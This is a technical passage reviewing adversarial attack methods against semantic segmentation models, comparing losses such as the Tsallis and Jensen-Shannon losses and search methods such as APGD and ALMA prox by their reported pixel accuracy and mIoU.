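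The largest weights fall on confident correct pixels, where the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. The product of weight and gradient length is greatest at a true-class probability of about 0.32, if the wrong classes keep the same relative probabilities. In the earlier example of 9,000 wrong pixels at 0.01 and 1,000 correct ones at 0.95, the weighting raises the correct pixels' share of the summed gradient lengths from 0.6% to 7.7%, a large improvement, but the wrong pixels still dominate.

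The Jensen-Shannon loss also follows the number of wrong pixels more closely. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the average loss starts at 0.28. It rises to 0.35 if the attack pushes the wrong pixel further and to 0.40 if it flips the correct one, so the more useful change now gives the higher loss.

### Why fading suits many labels and not one

Croce and colleagues call this fading "completely undesired" in image classification, because a confidently wrong prediction then produces almost no gradient and is hard to change. This is a serious problem when the aim is to correct the prediction, but an untargeted attack on a single label has already succeeded by the time the gradient fades. Until it succeeds, the weight changes only the length of the gradient, so a sign step is the same as with cross-entropy.

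With one label, then, the fading cannot help, and it can hurt a targeted attack. Suppose the target class starts with probability 10⁻¹². The targeted cross-entropy gradient is close to full strength, but the Jensen-Shannon weight multiplies it by about 10⁻¹¹. An attack whose step size depends on the gradient's length would hardly move, and 16-bit arithmetic would round the gradient to zero.

On a segmentation model, by contrast, the weights can change the direction of the step. Croce and colleagues also used the loss for targeted attacks that tried to make the model label every pixel as one class, such as grass or sky. At ε = 2/255, these attacks completely changed the output of an ordinary model. The pixels furthest from the target have the least weight here, but if all pixels start about equally far away, their weights are about equally small and cancel out.

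Many examples share a model's parameters during training, just as many pixels share a perturbation during an attack, but training has to fix wrong predictions rather than cause them. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) measured the effect of fading on image classifiers by comparing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which for a softmax classifier equals 2(1 − p_y). On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, cross-entropy reached a test accuracy of 39.92% after seven passes through the training data, while the mean absolute error never got above 38.29% in 2,000 passes.

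Zhang and Sabuncu were interested in fading because real datasets contain wrong labels. If the model confidently disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and a loss whose gradient fades there keeps the model from memorising it. They proposed a family of losses between the two extremes, which is also useful for attacks. But for adversarial training, Croce and colleagues found that none of their new losses improved on cross-entropy.

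### The Tsallis loss

Matyasko and colleagues base TsallisPGD on that same family, known as the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Zhang and Sabuncu's parameter is one minus the q used here. When q is close to 1, p_y^(1−q) is approximately 1 + (1 − q) ln p_y, so the loss approaches −ln p_y, the ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p_y, so the attack lowers the average true-class probability. For any q below 1, a pixel's loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − q).

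The derivative with respect to p_y is −p_y^(−q). Dividing by −1/p_y, the derivative of cross-entropy, gives a weight of

w = p_y^(1−q)

This weight comes from differentiating the loss, so the attacker doesn't have to decide whether to hold it constant, as they would with CosPGD. Raising p_y always lowers the loss, so the attack never pulls a wrong pixel back towards its correct label.

To find where a pixel has the most influence, Matyasko and colleagues multiply the lower bound on the squared cross-entropy gradient by the squared weight. Up to a constant, this gives

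p_y^(2(1−q)) · (1 − p_y)²

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p_y = 1/(1 − p_y), so the peak is at

p_y* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

This is the peak of a lower bound that assumes the wrong classes share their probability equally. If a single wrong class holds all of it, the gradient is longer but peaks in the same place. The formula is exact whenever the wrong classes keep fixed shares, but the true peak can move if those shares change with p_y.

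At q = 0, each pixel's weight is its true-class probability. In the 10,000-pixel example, assuming a single wrong class holds the remaining probability, a wrong pixel's gradient length drops from 1.40 to 0.014. A correct pixel's length barely changes, from 0.071 to 0.067. The 9,000 wrong pixels now sum to 126 and the 1,000 correct ones to 67, compared with 12,600 and 71 under cross-entropy. The balance at other values of q is:

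| q | Peak | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.95 | Share of summed lengths from correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 5.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 35% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 98% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.000001 | 0.86 | over 99.9% |

By q = −1, the loss nearly masks out pixels that are this badly misclassified. It has no sharp cutoff, so a pixel that has only just flipped still has some influence.

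Negative values of q emphasise high-confidence correct pixels, as Matyasko and colleagues describe, but only up to a point. Even at q = −2, a correct pixel with confidence 0.99 has less than a tenth of the influence of one at 0.75, because its cross-entropy gradient is so weak. Moving the peak influence to 0.99 would take q = −98. The Tsallis loss can almost completely remove the influence of wrong pixels, but it does much less to emphasise pixels that the model gets right with near certainty.

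### No single q wins everywhere

Matyasko and colleagues tested six constant values of q on one adversarially trained model per dataset. Each attack had 300 iterations of APGD and began with a larger ε than the final one. The table gives the pixel accuracy that remained, and its last column combines several values of q:

| Model and ε | q = −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
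| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| 1/255 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| UPerNet, VOC, 4/255 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| 8/255 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| 12/255 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, 4/255 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
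| 8/255 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
| 12/255 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |

Cross-entropy is never the best loss, and it falls far behind at larger perturbation budgets. On VOC at 12/255, it left 52.4% of pixels correctly classified, while the loss with q = −1 left 31.5%. Both attacks used the same search, so at least 20.9 points of the cross-entropy score came from the choice of loss rather than the model's robustness.

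On VOC and ADE20K, the best q falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the budget grows. Similarly, the Jensen-Shannon loss, which gradually reduces the influence of misclassified pixels, worked better at 4/255, while the masked loss, which removes them completely, worked better at 12/255. At 4/255, q values of −1 and below did even worse than cross-entropy, so ignoring misclassified pixels too thoroughly can weaken the attack more than letting them dominate the loss. On the Cityscapes model, however, the best q was lowest at the smallest budget.

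Reversion could explain why low q fails at small budgets. At q = −2, a pixel at 0.3 has only 18% of the peak influence, so the attack does little to keep it wrong if it has just flipped. At q = 0.5, the same pixel has almost the full peak influence. But with the 151 classes these experiments used on ADE20K, a pixel at 0.3 may well still be correct. In that case, an attack with low q puts little pressure on one of the easiest pixels to flip, which could also explain the failure. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

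The best value of q also depends on the metric. On Cityscapes at 0.25/255, q = −2 gave the lowest accuracy, but q = 0 gave the lowest mIoU, 32.5% against 33.8%.

The position of the peak predicts the results of other attacks surprisingly well. The Jensen-Shannon loss peaks at 0.32 and the Tsallis loss with q = 0.5 at 0.33. On the VOC model, Matyasko and colleagues' run of the Jensen-Shannon attack left accuracies of 88.7%, 74.0% and 38.4% at the three budgets, and q = 0.5 left 88.8%, 73.9% and 38.5%. In a two-class model, CosPGD with a constant weight peaks at 0.5, the same as q = 0. Although Agnihotri and colleagues derived their weight differently, from cosine similarity, CosPGD left 88.8%, 73.1% and 34.6% on the VOC model, against 88.9%, 73.1% and 34.2% for q = 0. Much of the difference between these attacks seems to come from how quickly a pixel's influence fades as its prediction becomes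 wrong.

Combining several values of q beat the best single value in every row, and on VOC at 12/255 it lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 27.2%. Matyasko and colleagues infer that different values expose different vulnerable pixels. For accuracy, however, the combination keeps one whole perturbation per image, the one that leaves the fewest correct pixels. The gain therefore shows that the best q varies between images, but it is weaker evidence about pixels within an image. The combination also requires several full runs. Some of the gain would probably appear if an attacker repeated a single q from several random starting points, but the experiment did not include that control.

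### Sweeping q during the attack

TsallisPGD changes q linearly from start to finish to try to get some of the benefit of several values in one run. Matyasko and colleagues tested six schedules, combining starting values of −3, −2 and −1 with final values of 0.5 and 1, on validation images kept separate from the final test. They ranked the schedules for each combination of model and budget, then averaged the ranks. The schedule from −2 to 1 had the best average rank, and they used it everywhere afterwards without further tuning.

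The gradient peaks at a true-class probability of 0.75 at the start of the attack, 0.67 a third of the way through, 0.5 after two thirds and 0.33 after five sixths, and the peak then drops to zero. Most of the attack therefore concentrates on correct and borderline pixels, and only the last part gives wrong pixels the weight they have under cross-entropy. Halfway through, SegPGD weights correct pixels only 3 times as heavily as wrong ones. TsallisPGD has q = −0.5 at that point and gives a correct pixel at 0.95 more than 900 times the weight of a wrong one at 0.01.

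On the three models in the table, the sweep did about as well as the best constant q. It left accuracy the same or lower in all nine settings, by at most 0.8 points. This small lead may not be real, because the cross-entropy results differ by up to 1.6 points between the two experiments. On VOC at 12/255 the sweep left 30.7% accuracy, so it captured little of the gain from combining separate runs. The clearer benefit is that an attacker doesn't need to find the right q for each model and budget. With this single schedule, TsallisPGD had the best average rank among the attacks that Matyasko and colleagues compared.

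All six candidate schedules rise, so choosing among them shows which rising schedule works best but not whether q should rise at all. The runs in the search also shrink the budget, from twice the final ε to one and a half times and then to the final value. If q changes steadily across the whole run, its lowest values coincide with the largest budgets, where low values did best on VOC and ADE20K. A rising q might therefore work because the budget shrinks rather than because of the order in which it reaches the pixels.

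### Starting with the least certain pixels

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* recommends the reverse order. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with correctly classified pixels that the model is unsure about and spreads to more confident ones. This is meant to weaken the model's use of context, since more stable pixels lose some of the support that kept them correct once their uncertain neighbours are misclassified.

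Each iteration works as follows:

1. Run the model and find the pixels it still labels correctly.
2. Keep those whose highest class probability is below a threshold τ.
3. Multiply the cross-entropy of each kept pixel by 0.7 if its label is an object class and by 0.3 if it is background.
4. Take a step that raises the average of these losses, then raise the threshold.

The threshold starts at 0.8 and follows

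τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t)

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.800 | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

EroSeg's gradual spread ends early. After five iterations, the attack excludes only correct pixels with confidence above 99.6%, whose cross-entropy gradient is tiny. From then on, EroSeg is nearly the same as masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. Even in the first few steps, the threshold removes little of the gradient, since a correct pixel at 0.95 has about a tenth of the gradient of one at 0.5.

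The EroSeg tests used DeepLabv3 and PSPNet on VOC, with ε = 8/255 and between 3 and 50 iterations. EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 5% after seven iterations and below 3% after ten. In the same paper, ten iterations of PGD on ordinarily trained models reduced mIoU to 8.60% for DeepLabv3 and 8.11% for PSPNet. EroSeg also beat SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every number of iterations tested.

It is less certain that the order of the pixels caused this, because EroSeg differs from PGD in dropping misclassified pixels, delaying confident ones and favouring objects, all at once. The foreground weight alone could matter a lot, because 20 of the 21 VOC classes are objects and mIoU counts every class equally. In a preliminary test, attacking only the foreground was stronger than attacking all the pixels. When the paper varied the initial threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, performance stabilised at 0.8, which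 suggests that delaying fewer pixels makes little difference. The paper doesn't compare EroSeg with plain masked cross-entropy, which would isolate the effect of the threshold.

Another preliminary test supplied the main argument for starting with uncertain pixels. Attacking only the correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect, while attacking the less confident ones worked. But the cross-entropy gradient is zero at a confidence of 1, so the attack had no direction to follow. The test therefore shows that cross-entropy can't attack these pixels, but not whether another loss could. The difference between two logits, which DAG uses, would make a fairer test because its gradient has the same length at every confidence.

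### Earlier losses that favour easy pixels

The idea of concentrating on vulnerable pixels is older than EroSeg. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, borrowed it from research on provable defences. A pixel's certified radius is the size of perturbation up to which its predicted label provably cannot change. To estimate it, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image several times, average the model's probabilities, and take the highest one, p_max. The radius r and the pixel's weight in the loss are

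r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_max) and w = 1 / (1 + exp(2r − 4))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A small radius means a fragile prediction and gets a large weight.

This gave an average relative gain of 13.9% over PGD across three datasets, three models and three ways of measuring the perturbation. But the published settings are hard to reconcile with the formula. With the default σ = 0.001, a pixel at 0.5 has a weight of 0.9820 and one at 0.999 has 0.9819, which would make the attack practically identical to PGD. If the code measures the radius in units of σ, the weights are 0.98 and 0.10, and a real difference from PGD is plausible.

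Even with those larger differences, the weights do little to reduce swamping. They depend on how confident the model is in its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, so a confidently wrong pixel does not lose much more weight than a confidently correct one. In the 10,000-pixel example, the correct pixels' share would rise only from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, tried both kinds of remedy. One of their losses favours easy pixels. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by exp(E), where E is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model spreads them. A prediction split equally between two classes gets a weight of 2, and a completely certain one gets 1. They also tried three measures based on gaps between class probabilities. The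 results were similar, but entropy was slightly better in one of the attacks, so they kept it.

Their other loss sets a pixel's cross-entropy to zero once the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%. This is an untargeted version of Metzen and colleagues' threshold, with the same safety margin against the pixel changing back.

Maag and Fischer added these losses to several existing attacks on four segmentation networks, using Cityscapes and VOC. Dropping confident errors generally worked better than the entropy weight on both datasets. The weighting improved PGD the most, increasing the share of misclassified pixels by up to 62.5 percentage points. ALMA prox had little room to improve because it already made the networks misclassify over 99% of the pixels. Combining the two losses was no better than dropping confident errors alone.

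The entropy loss performs poorly because the wrong pixels still swamp the correct ones. A confidently wrong pixel has low entropy, but its weight never falls below 1. In the 10,000-pixel example, the wrong pixels have a weight of 1.06 and the correct ones 1.22, which raises the correct pixels' share only from 0.56% to 0.64%. The 75% rule raises it to 100%.

Maag and Fischer also put their loss into the code for the certified-radius attack, in place of its own weights, and attacked a PSPNet on VOC. The shares of misclassified pixels were:

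| Weighting | ℓ2 limit, ε = 1 | ℓ∞ limit, ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 59.92% | 82.50% |
| Confident errors dropped | 86.54% | 99.69% |

The certified-radius version also took 1.4 times as long per image. In all these comparisons, removing confidently wrong pixels helped much more than favouring fragile ones.

### Do the two orders really conflict?

No published experiment compares the two orders directly. Matyasko and colleagues did not use EroSeg as a baseline. The EroSeg experiments predate TsallisPGD and also omit the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses. Maag and Fischer's work comes closest, but their entropy weight favours uncertain pixels, whether or not they are classified correctly, and does not shift towards confident ones during the attack.

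The disagreement is also smaller than the two descriptions suggest. TsallisPGD's peak starts at 0.75, which is within EroSeg's starting range of below 0.8. The attacks differ more in how they end. EroSeg's final loss includes almost every correct pixel and no wrong ones, while TsallisPGD's is close to ordinary cross-entropy, which gives wrong pixels the most influence. EroSeg therefore has no protection against wrong pixels reverting to correct in its last iterations, while TsallisPGD has a great deal.

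Which approach works better may depend on the number of iterations. In ten steps, an attacker has little time to move confident pixels, so it makes sense to flip the easy ones first. An attack of 300 steps has time to flip the easy pixels later, so it can start with the confident ones, which usually have to move furthest. EroSeg's results come from runs of at most 50 iterations and TsallisPGD's from runs of 300, so both recommendations could be right for the number of iterations used.

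A simple test would be to run TsallisPGD's sweep of q backwards, from 1 to −2, at a constant ε, and compare it with the forward sweep and the best constant q at 10 and 300 iterations. Adding EroSeg's threshold to masked cross-entropy, with the same weight for objects and background, would show whether the early concentration on uncertain pixels has any effect by itself. In both cases, grouping pixels by their confidence before the attack would show which pixels each order fails to flip.

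## Changing the search instead of the loss

A better loss gives an attack better directions, but the attack still has to search the range of allowed changes well. Croce and colleagues saw runs sometimes get stuck regardless of the loss, which suggests that the search causes part of the stall.

### Stuck search or useless gradients?

Accuracy still fell to zero when they raised the perturbation budget ε, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. In gradient masking, adversarial perturbations exist, but the model's gradients are too weak or erratic to lead an attack to them. A larger budget would then allow larger perturbations without making the gradients more useful, so some pixels would probably stay correct.

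Like the unlimited attack that Pintor and colleagues suggest, this does not show whether the model is robust at the original ε. Proving that a search was stuck requires finding a better perturbation within the same ε.

The gradients may also be at fault on some models but not others. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) concluded that models trained with DDC-AT, an early method of adversarial training for segmentation, only appeared robust because their gradients were obfuscated. To break these models, they needed attacks that also disturbed the features inside the backbone.

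Swamping could explain part of the same result. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT PSPNet on Cityscapes at ε = 1/255. Pixel accuracy fell to 16.2% when they used cross-entropy and to 2.7% when they masked the misclassified pixels. Both attacks follow the gradient of the model's output, so that gradient must have carried useful information.

### How APGD chooses its steps

Croce and Hein designed APGD for classifiers. They had found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results either. PGD also takes the same steps whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000, and it doesn't react when progress stops. APGD works as follows:

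1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to carry an input value from one edge of its allowed range to the other.
2. At each iteration, combine three quarters of a new PGD step with one quarter of the previous move.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the best loss has not improved since then and the last checkpoint left the step size alone.
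5. After halving, go back to the best image and continue from there.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time before it can begin to refine. At ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16 brightness levels, and four halvings reduce it to one.

On adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, Croce and Hein compared APGD with 1,000 iterations of PGD at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD whatever the step size, but the difference in accuracy was small. Across 43 classifiers attacked with cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD setting that most often did best.

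Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) adapted the steps differently from APGD. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, they replaced the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that scales each input value's step by the recent size of its gradient. They ran it for 200 iterations, projecting after each one. They also used eight existing attacks or variants, and none of the attacks dominated all the others.

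### Why a masked loss misleads APGD

Because a masked loss can fall when an attack succeeds, it misleads APGD about which image to keep as well as about the step size. Suppose a two-class model labels 10,000 pixels. Half are correct with a true-class probability of 0.6, and half are wrong with 0.2. One step then flips 4,000 of the correct pixels by lowering their probability to 0.4:

| Loss, averaged over all pixels | Before the step | After the step |
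|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.06 | 1.22 |

The masked loss is lower after this excellent step, so APGD would keep the earlier image as its best. When it next halved its step size, it would return to that image and lose all 4,000 pixels gained. Croce and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask only to the gradient. Choosing the best image by its pixel accuracy would be safer still, since ordinary cross-entropy can also rank images wrongly.

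### Starting with a larger budget

To get runs unstuck, Croce and colleagues start with a larger perturbation budget than the one they are testing, then reduce it. The first 90 of 300 iterations use 2ε, the next 90 use 1.5ε and the last 120 use ε. Between stages, the attack projects the image onto the smaller range and continues from there.

With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 might climb to 116 in the first stage. The projection lowers it to 112 for the second stage and, if it is still at 112 when that stage ends, to 108 for the third. The projection doesn't change a value that has moved only to 105. The attack runs 60% of its iterations on images that may exceed the final limit, so those iterations are useful only if they lead to a better starting point.

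The schedule comes from *Mind the Box*, in which Croce and Hein (2021) attacked image classifiers under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes. They used limits of 3ε, 2ε and ε, with the same split of iterations. They argued that the strongest perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional edges of the allowed region, which an attack may need many iterations to find. In a larger region, the same points lie in the interior, where they are easier to reach.

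That argument fits the ℓ∞ limit less well, because sign steps push many values to the edge of their range within a few iterations anyway. On a segmentation model, the extra room may instead help by pushing more pixels past the decision boundary. Even if some become correct again when the perturbation shrinks, the last stage could start with more pixels wrong, or nearly wrong, than a fresh run would.

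Croce and colleagues ran the radius-reduction schedule for 300 iterations and compared it with a single run of the same length at constant ε and with three 100-iteration runs from different random starts. They attacked their adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC at ε = 8/255 and 12/255. Reducing the radius produced the lowest pixel accuracy for almost every loss, with especially large gains at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in every case. It also did better when they combined attacks that used different losses.

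With the same loss and number of iterations, a different search found stronger perturbations within the same limit. Some of the constant-ε runs had therefore stopped before reaching the strongest perturbation possible, which the larger-ε observation could not establish. The new search may not reach it either, and the test covers only one model.

### Restarts or longer runs

Random restarts help when an attack's result depends on its starting point, but they make each run shorter when the total number of steps is fixed. Rony and colleagues compared one 40-step PGD run with four 10-step runs, measuring the smallest perturbation limit, in brightness levels, at which PGD flipped the predictions for 99% of an image's pixels.

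They tried cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein had introduced for classifiers. DLR takes the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, and divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. The median budgets were:

| Model and loss | One run of 40 steps | Four runs of 10 steps |
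|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, VOC, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 24.90 |
| DeepLabV3+, VOC, DLR | 7.22 | 4.42 |
| HRNet, VOC, cross-entropy | 152.08 | 66.93 |
| HRNet, VOC, DLR | 11.11 | 10.46 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes, DLR | 17.75 | Failed on at least half the images |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes, DLR | 84.22 | 110.82 |

Restarts helped on VOC but hurt on Cityscapes, where cross-entropy failed on at least half the images with or without them. Ten steps may be too few to flip nearly all of the about two million pixels in a full Cityscapes image. Changing the loss made a larger difference than restarting in most of these cases.

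### How much a better search gains

When Croce and colleagues compared their new losses with SegPGD and CosPGD, they ran those two attacks with plain PGD at a constant ε, so the comparison mixed the effect of the loss with that of the search. Matyasko and colleagues later gave every loss the same search, APGD with a shrinking budget. Both groups used 300 iterations. The pixel accuracy left by SegPGD changed as follows, with the plain PGD result first:

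| Adversarially trained model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 88.7 → 88.7 | 74.2 → 73.0 | 45.3 → 35.9 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 55.9 → 55.9 | 28.5 → 28.4 | 5.5 → 5.3 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 57.3 → 55.5 | 38.5 → 34.3 | 17.4 → 10.4 |

The improvement ranges from zero to more than nine points. Other differences between the two sets of experiments probably matter little, because results barely changed for the losses that used the better search in both. On the VOC model at 12/255, masked cross-entropy left 31.5% both times, and the Jensen-Shannon loss left 38.6% and then 38.4%.

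CosPGD improved even more on that model, from 56.6% to 34.6%. Some of the improvement may come from its weights, since Croce and colleagues used the sigmoid version.

As the previous section showed, plain cross-entropy leaves more than half of that model's pixels correct even with the improved search. A better search can therefore make attacks with a reasonable loss much stronger and still not make a poor loss effective.

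### One constraint for every pixel

ALMA prox, the attack by Rony and colleagues, reverses the problem. It does not fix ε and flip as many pixels as it can, but looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the pixels wrong:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to dᵢ < 0 for every pixel i

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any input value, and dᵢ is essentially the DLR gap of pixel i. It is positive while the pixel is classified correctly and negative once it is misclassified. In practice, flipping 99% of the pixels is enough.

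The attack replaces each pixel's constraint with a penalty that has its own weight, called a multiplier. The multiplier tends to grow while the pixel stays correct and shrinks once it is wrong. SegPGD and CosPGD set a pixel's weight from its current prediction, but a multiplier also reflects how long the pixel has stayed correct.

With the published starting settings, the penalty on a wrong pixel has a slope of μ/(1 − d)², where μ is the multiplier. At d = −0.5, the slope is 0.44μ. Each new multiplier is 80% of the old one plus 20% of this slope. If the pixel stays at d = −0.5 for ten iterations, its multiplier falls from 1 to 0.31 and its slope falls from 0.44 to 0.14. A pixel still correct at d = 0.5 keeps a slope of about 1, so its constraint counts about seven times as much. If the wrong pixel becomes correct again, its penalty immediately gets steeper.

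This approach is an augmented Lagrangian method. Standard versions hold the multipliers fixed until the problem is nearly solved, then update the multipliers and repeat. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced the original ALMA for classifiers. It found the standard versions uncompetitive and instead updated the perturbation and the multipliers together at every iteration.

After each gradient step on the penalties, ALMA prox shrinks the perturbation δ with a proximal step, which cuts every change above some level β down to β. In the simplest case, it picks β so that the total amount cut equals the step size. With changes of 5, 4 and 1 and a step size of 3, β is 3 and the changes become 3, 3 and 1. Following the gradient of ‖δ‖∞ would reduce only the largest change, the 5. PGD's projection also cuts large changes down to a limit, but the user fixes that limit in advance.

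The attack balances the two aims with one scale factor for all the constraints. While fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified, it raises the factor by about 2% per iteration, up to a set maximum. Once 99% are misclassified, it lowers the factor so that the perturbation can shrink.

### What ALMA prox costs and achieves

ALMA prox runs for 500 iterations, which took 28 seconds per VOC image and 162 seconds per Cityscapes image on DeepLabV3+. The faster version of DAG, which stops as soon as it succeeds, took 2 and 20 seconds. The millions of constraints add little to ALMA prox's running time. PGD took about as long as ALMA prox when Rony and colleagues searched for its smallest successful budget, because it needed a similar number of passes through the model.

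The table shows the median perturbation, in brightness levels, that three attacks needed to flip 99% of the pixels. PDPGD, a classifier attack that Rony and colleagues adapted, also gives each pixel its own multiplier.

| Model | DAG | PDPGD | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, VOC | 5.69 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| HRNet, VOC | 8.80 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 6.30 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 8.83 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
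| DeepLabV3 with DDC-AT, VOC | 12.05 | 3.53 | 0.78 |
| DeepLabV3 with DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 16.99 | 43.61 | 0.81 |

Both attacks with multipliers beat DAG by a wide margin on the ordinary models, which suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping a separate weight for each pixel. PDPGD is less reliable, as its last result shows. Its multipliers share a fixed total, so when Rony and colleagues dropped the hardest pixels during the run, the remaining weights jumped and began to oscillate. ALMA prox did not have this problem because its multipliers are independent.

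Many of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file. If no colour value changes by more than 0.24 levels, rounding to whole levels removes the perturbation. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor the others they tested produces valid 8-bit images. The results are still informative about the model, but they don't show that an attacker could use these perturbations in a saved photograph.

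### Two goals, two kinds of success

In the earlier comparison on 160 VOC images and an adversarially trained UPerNet, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images at 32/255, while APGD with masked cross-entropy failed on none, although Croce and colleagues gave ALMA prox 500 iterations and APGD 300.

ALMA prox may have been limited by its default step size, which falls from about a quarter of a brightness level to a fortieth. If each step changes a value by roughly that much, 500 steps cover only 50 to 70 levels, even if they all go in the same direction. That is plenty for a model that breaks at 0.3 levels, but it leaves little room to change direction on one that breaks only at 20 or 30. Running ALMA prox with larger steps on the same model would test this.

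The 77% is also a share of images, not of pixels. An image with 98% of its pixels wrong at 32/255 still counts as unbroken, because the threshold is 99%. An attack with a fixed budget improves its result with every extra pixel it flips. Once ALMA prox has passed 99%, flipping more pixels doesn't improve its result, so it uses its remaining iterations to make the perturbation smaller.

To use both kinds of attack in one evaluation, Halmosi and colleagues shrink any ALMA prox perturbation that exceeds ε until it fits, then measure the remaining accuracy. This makes the scores comparable but puts ALMA prox at a disadvantage on robust models, because it optimizes each perturbation to work at full size. The shrunken version may leave many pixels correct that a search within ε would have flipped.

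## How the plateaus of different attacks compare

The score at which an attack levels off depends on the model, the loss, the search method and the number of iterations. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, so two papers can report very different plateaus for nominally the same attack on the same model.

### How many iterations an attack needs

Whether PGD levels off early depends heavily on the model. In the scores from Gu and colleagues in the first section, PGD plateaued early on a standard VOC PSPNet. It did not on a Cityscapes PSPNet adversarially trained with 3-step attacks, where mIoU fell from 28.79 after 10 iterations to 3.95 after 100. PGD did plateau on the same network trained with 7-step attacks, with mIoU of 26.00, 24.75, 23.86 and 22.8 after 10, 20, 40 and 100 iterations. The 3-step model looks slightly more robust than the 7-step model after 10 iterations,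 but after 100 its mIoU is less than a fifth as high.

A flat curve doesn't mean that the attack has reached the model's limit. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a standard DeepLabv3 on VOC at ε ≈ 8/255 and measured the remaining mIoU:

| Attack | 3 iterations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 6.84 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
| APGD | 13.74 | 6.50 | 6.11 | 5.30 | 5.14 |
| SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 3.31 | 2.69 | 2.15 |
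| CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

PGD gained nothing from its last 90 iterations. CosPGD, with the same ε and step size, reduced the mIoU almost to zero, so PGD was missing perturbations that break the model. APGD, which adapts its step size and presumably used ordinary cross-entropy, ended with an mIoU less than two points below PGD's, so the loss was a much bigger obstacle than the step size on this model.

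In example images from the same experiment, PGD and SegPGD had changed most of the predicted labels to a single class after 40 iterations. That class was already present in the image, so the region that really belonged to it kept its correct label. CosPGD changed this region to a third class. These are a few selected images, so they don't show how often such regions account for the remaining correct pixels.

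CosPGD doesn't always bring mIoU close to zero on standard models. With an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 on the same network, mIoU under CosPGD fell from 18.68 after 10 iterations to 10.97 after 100, while under PGD it fell from 27.61 to 19.84. Both declines were slowing, and the two scores were still almost nine points apart after 100 iterations.

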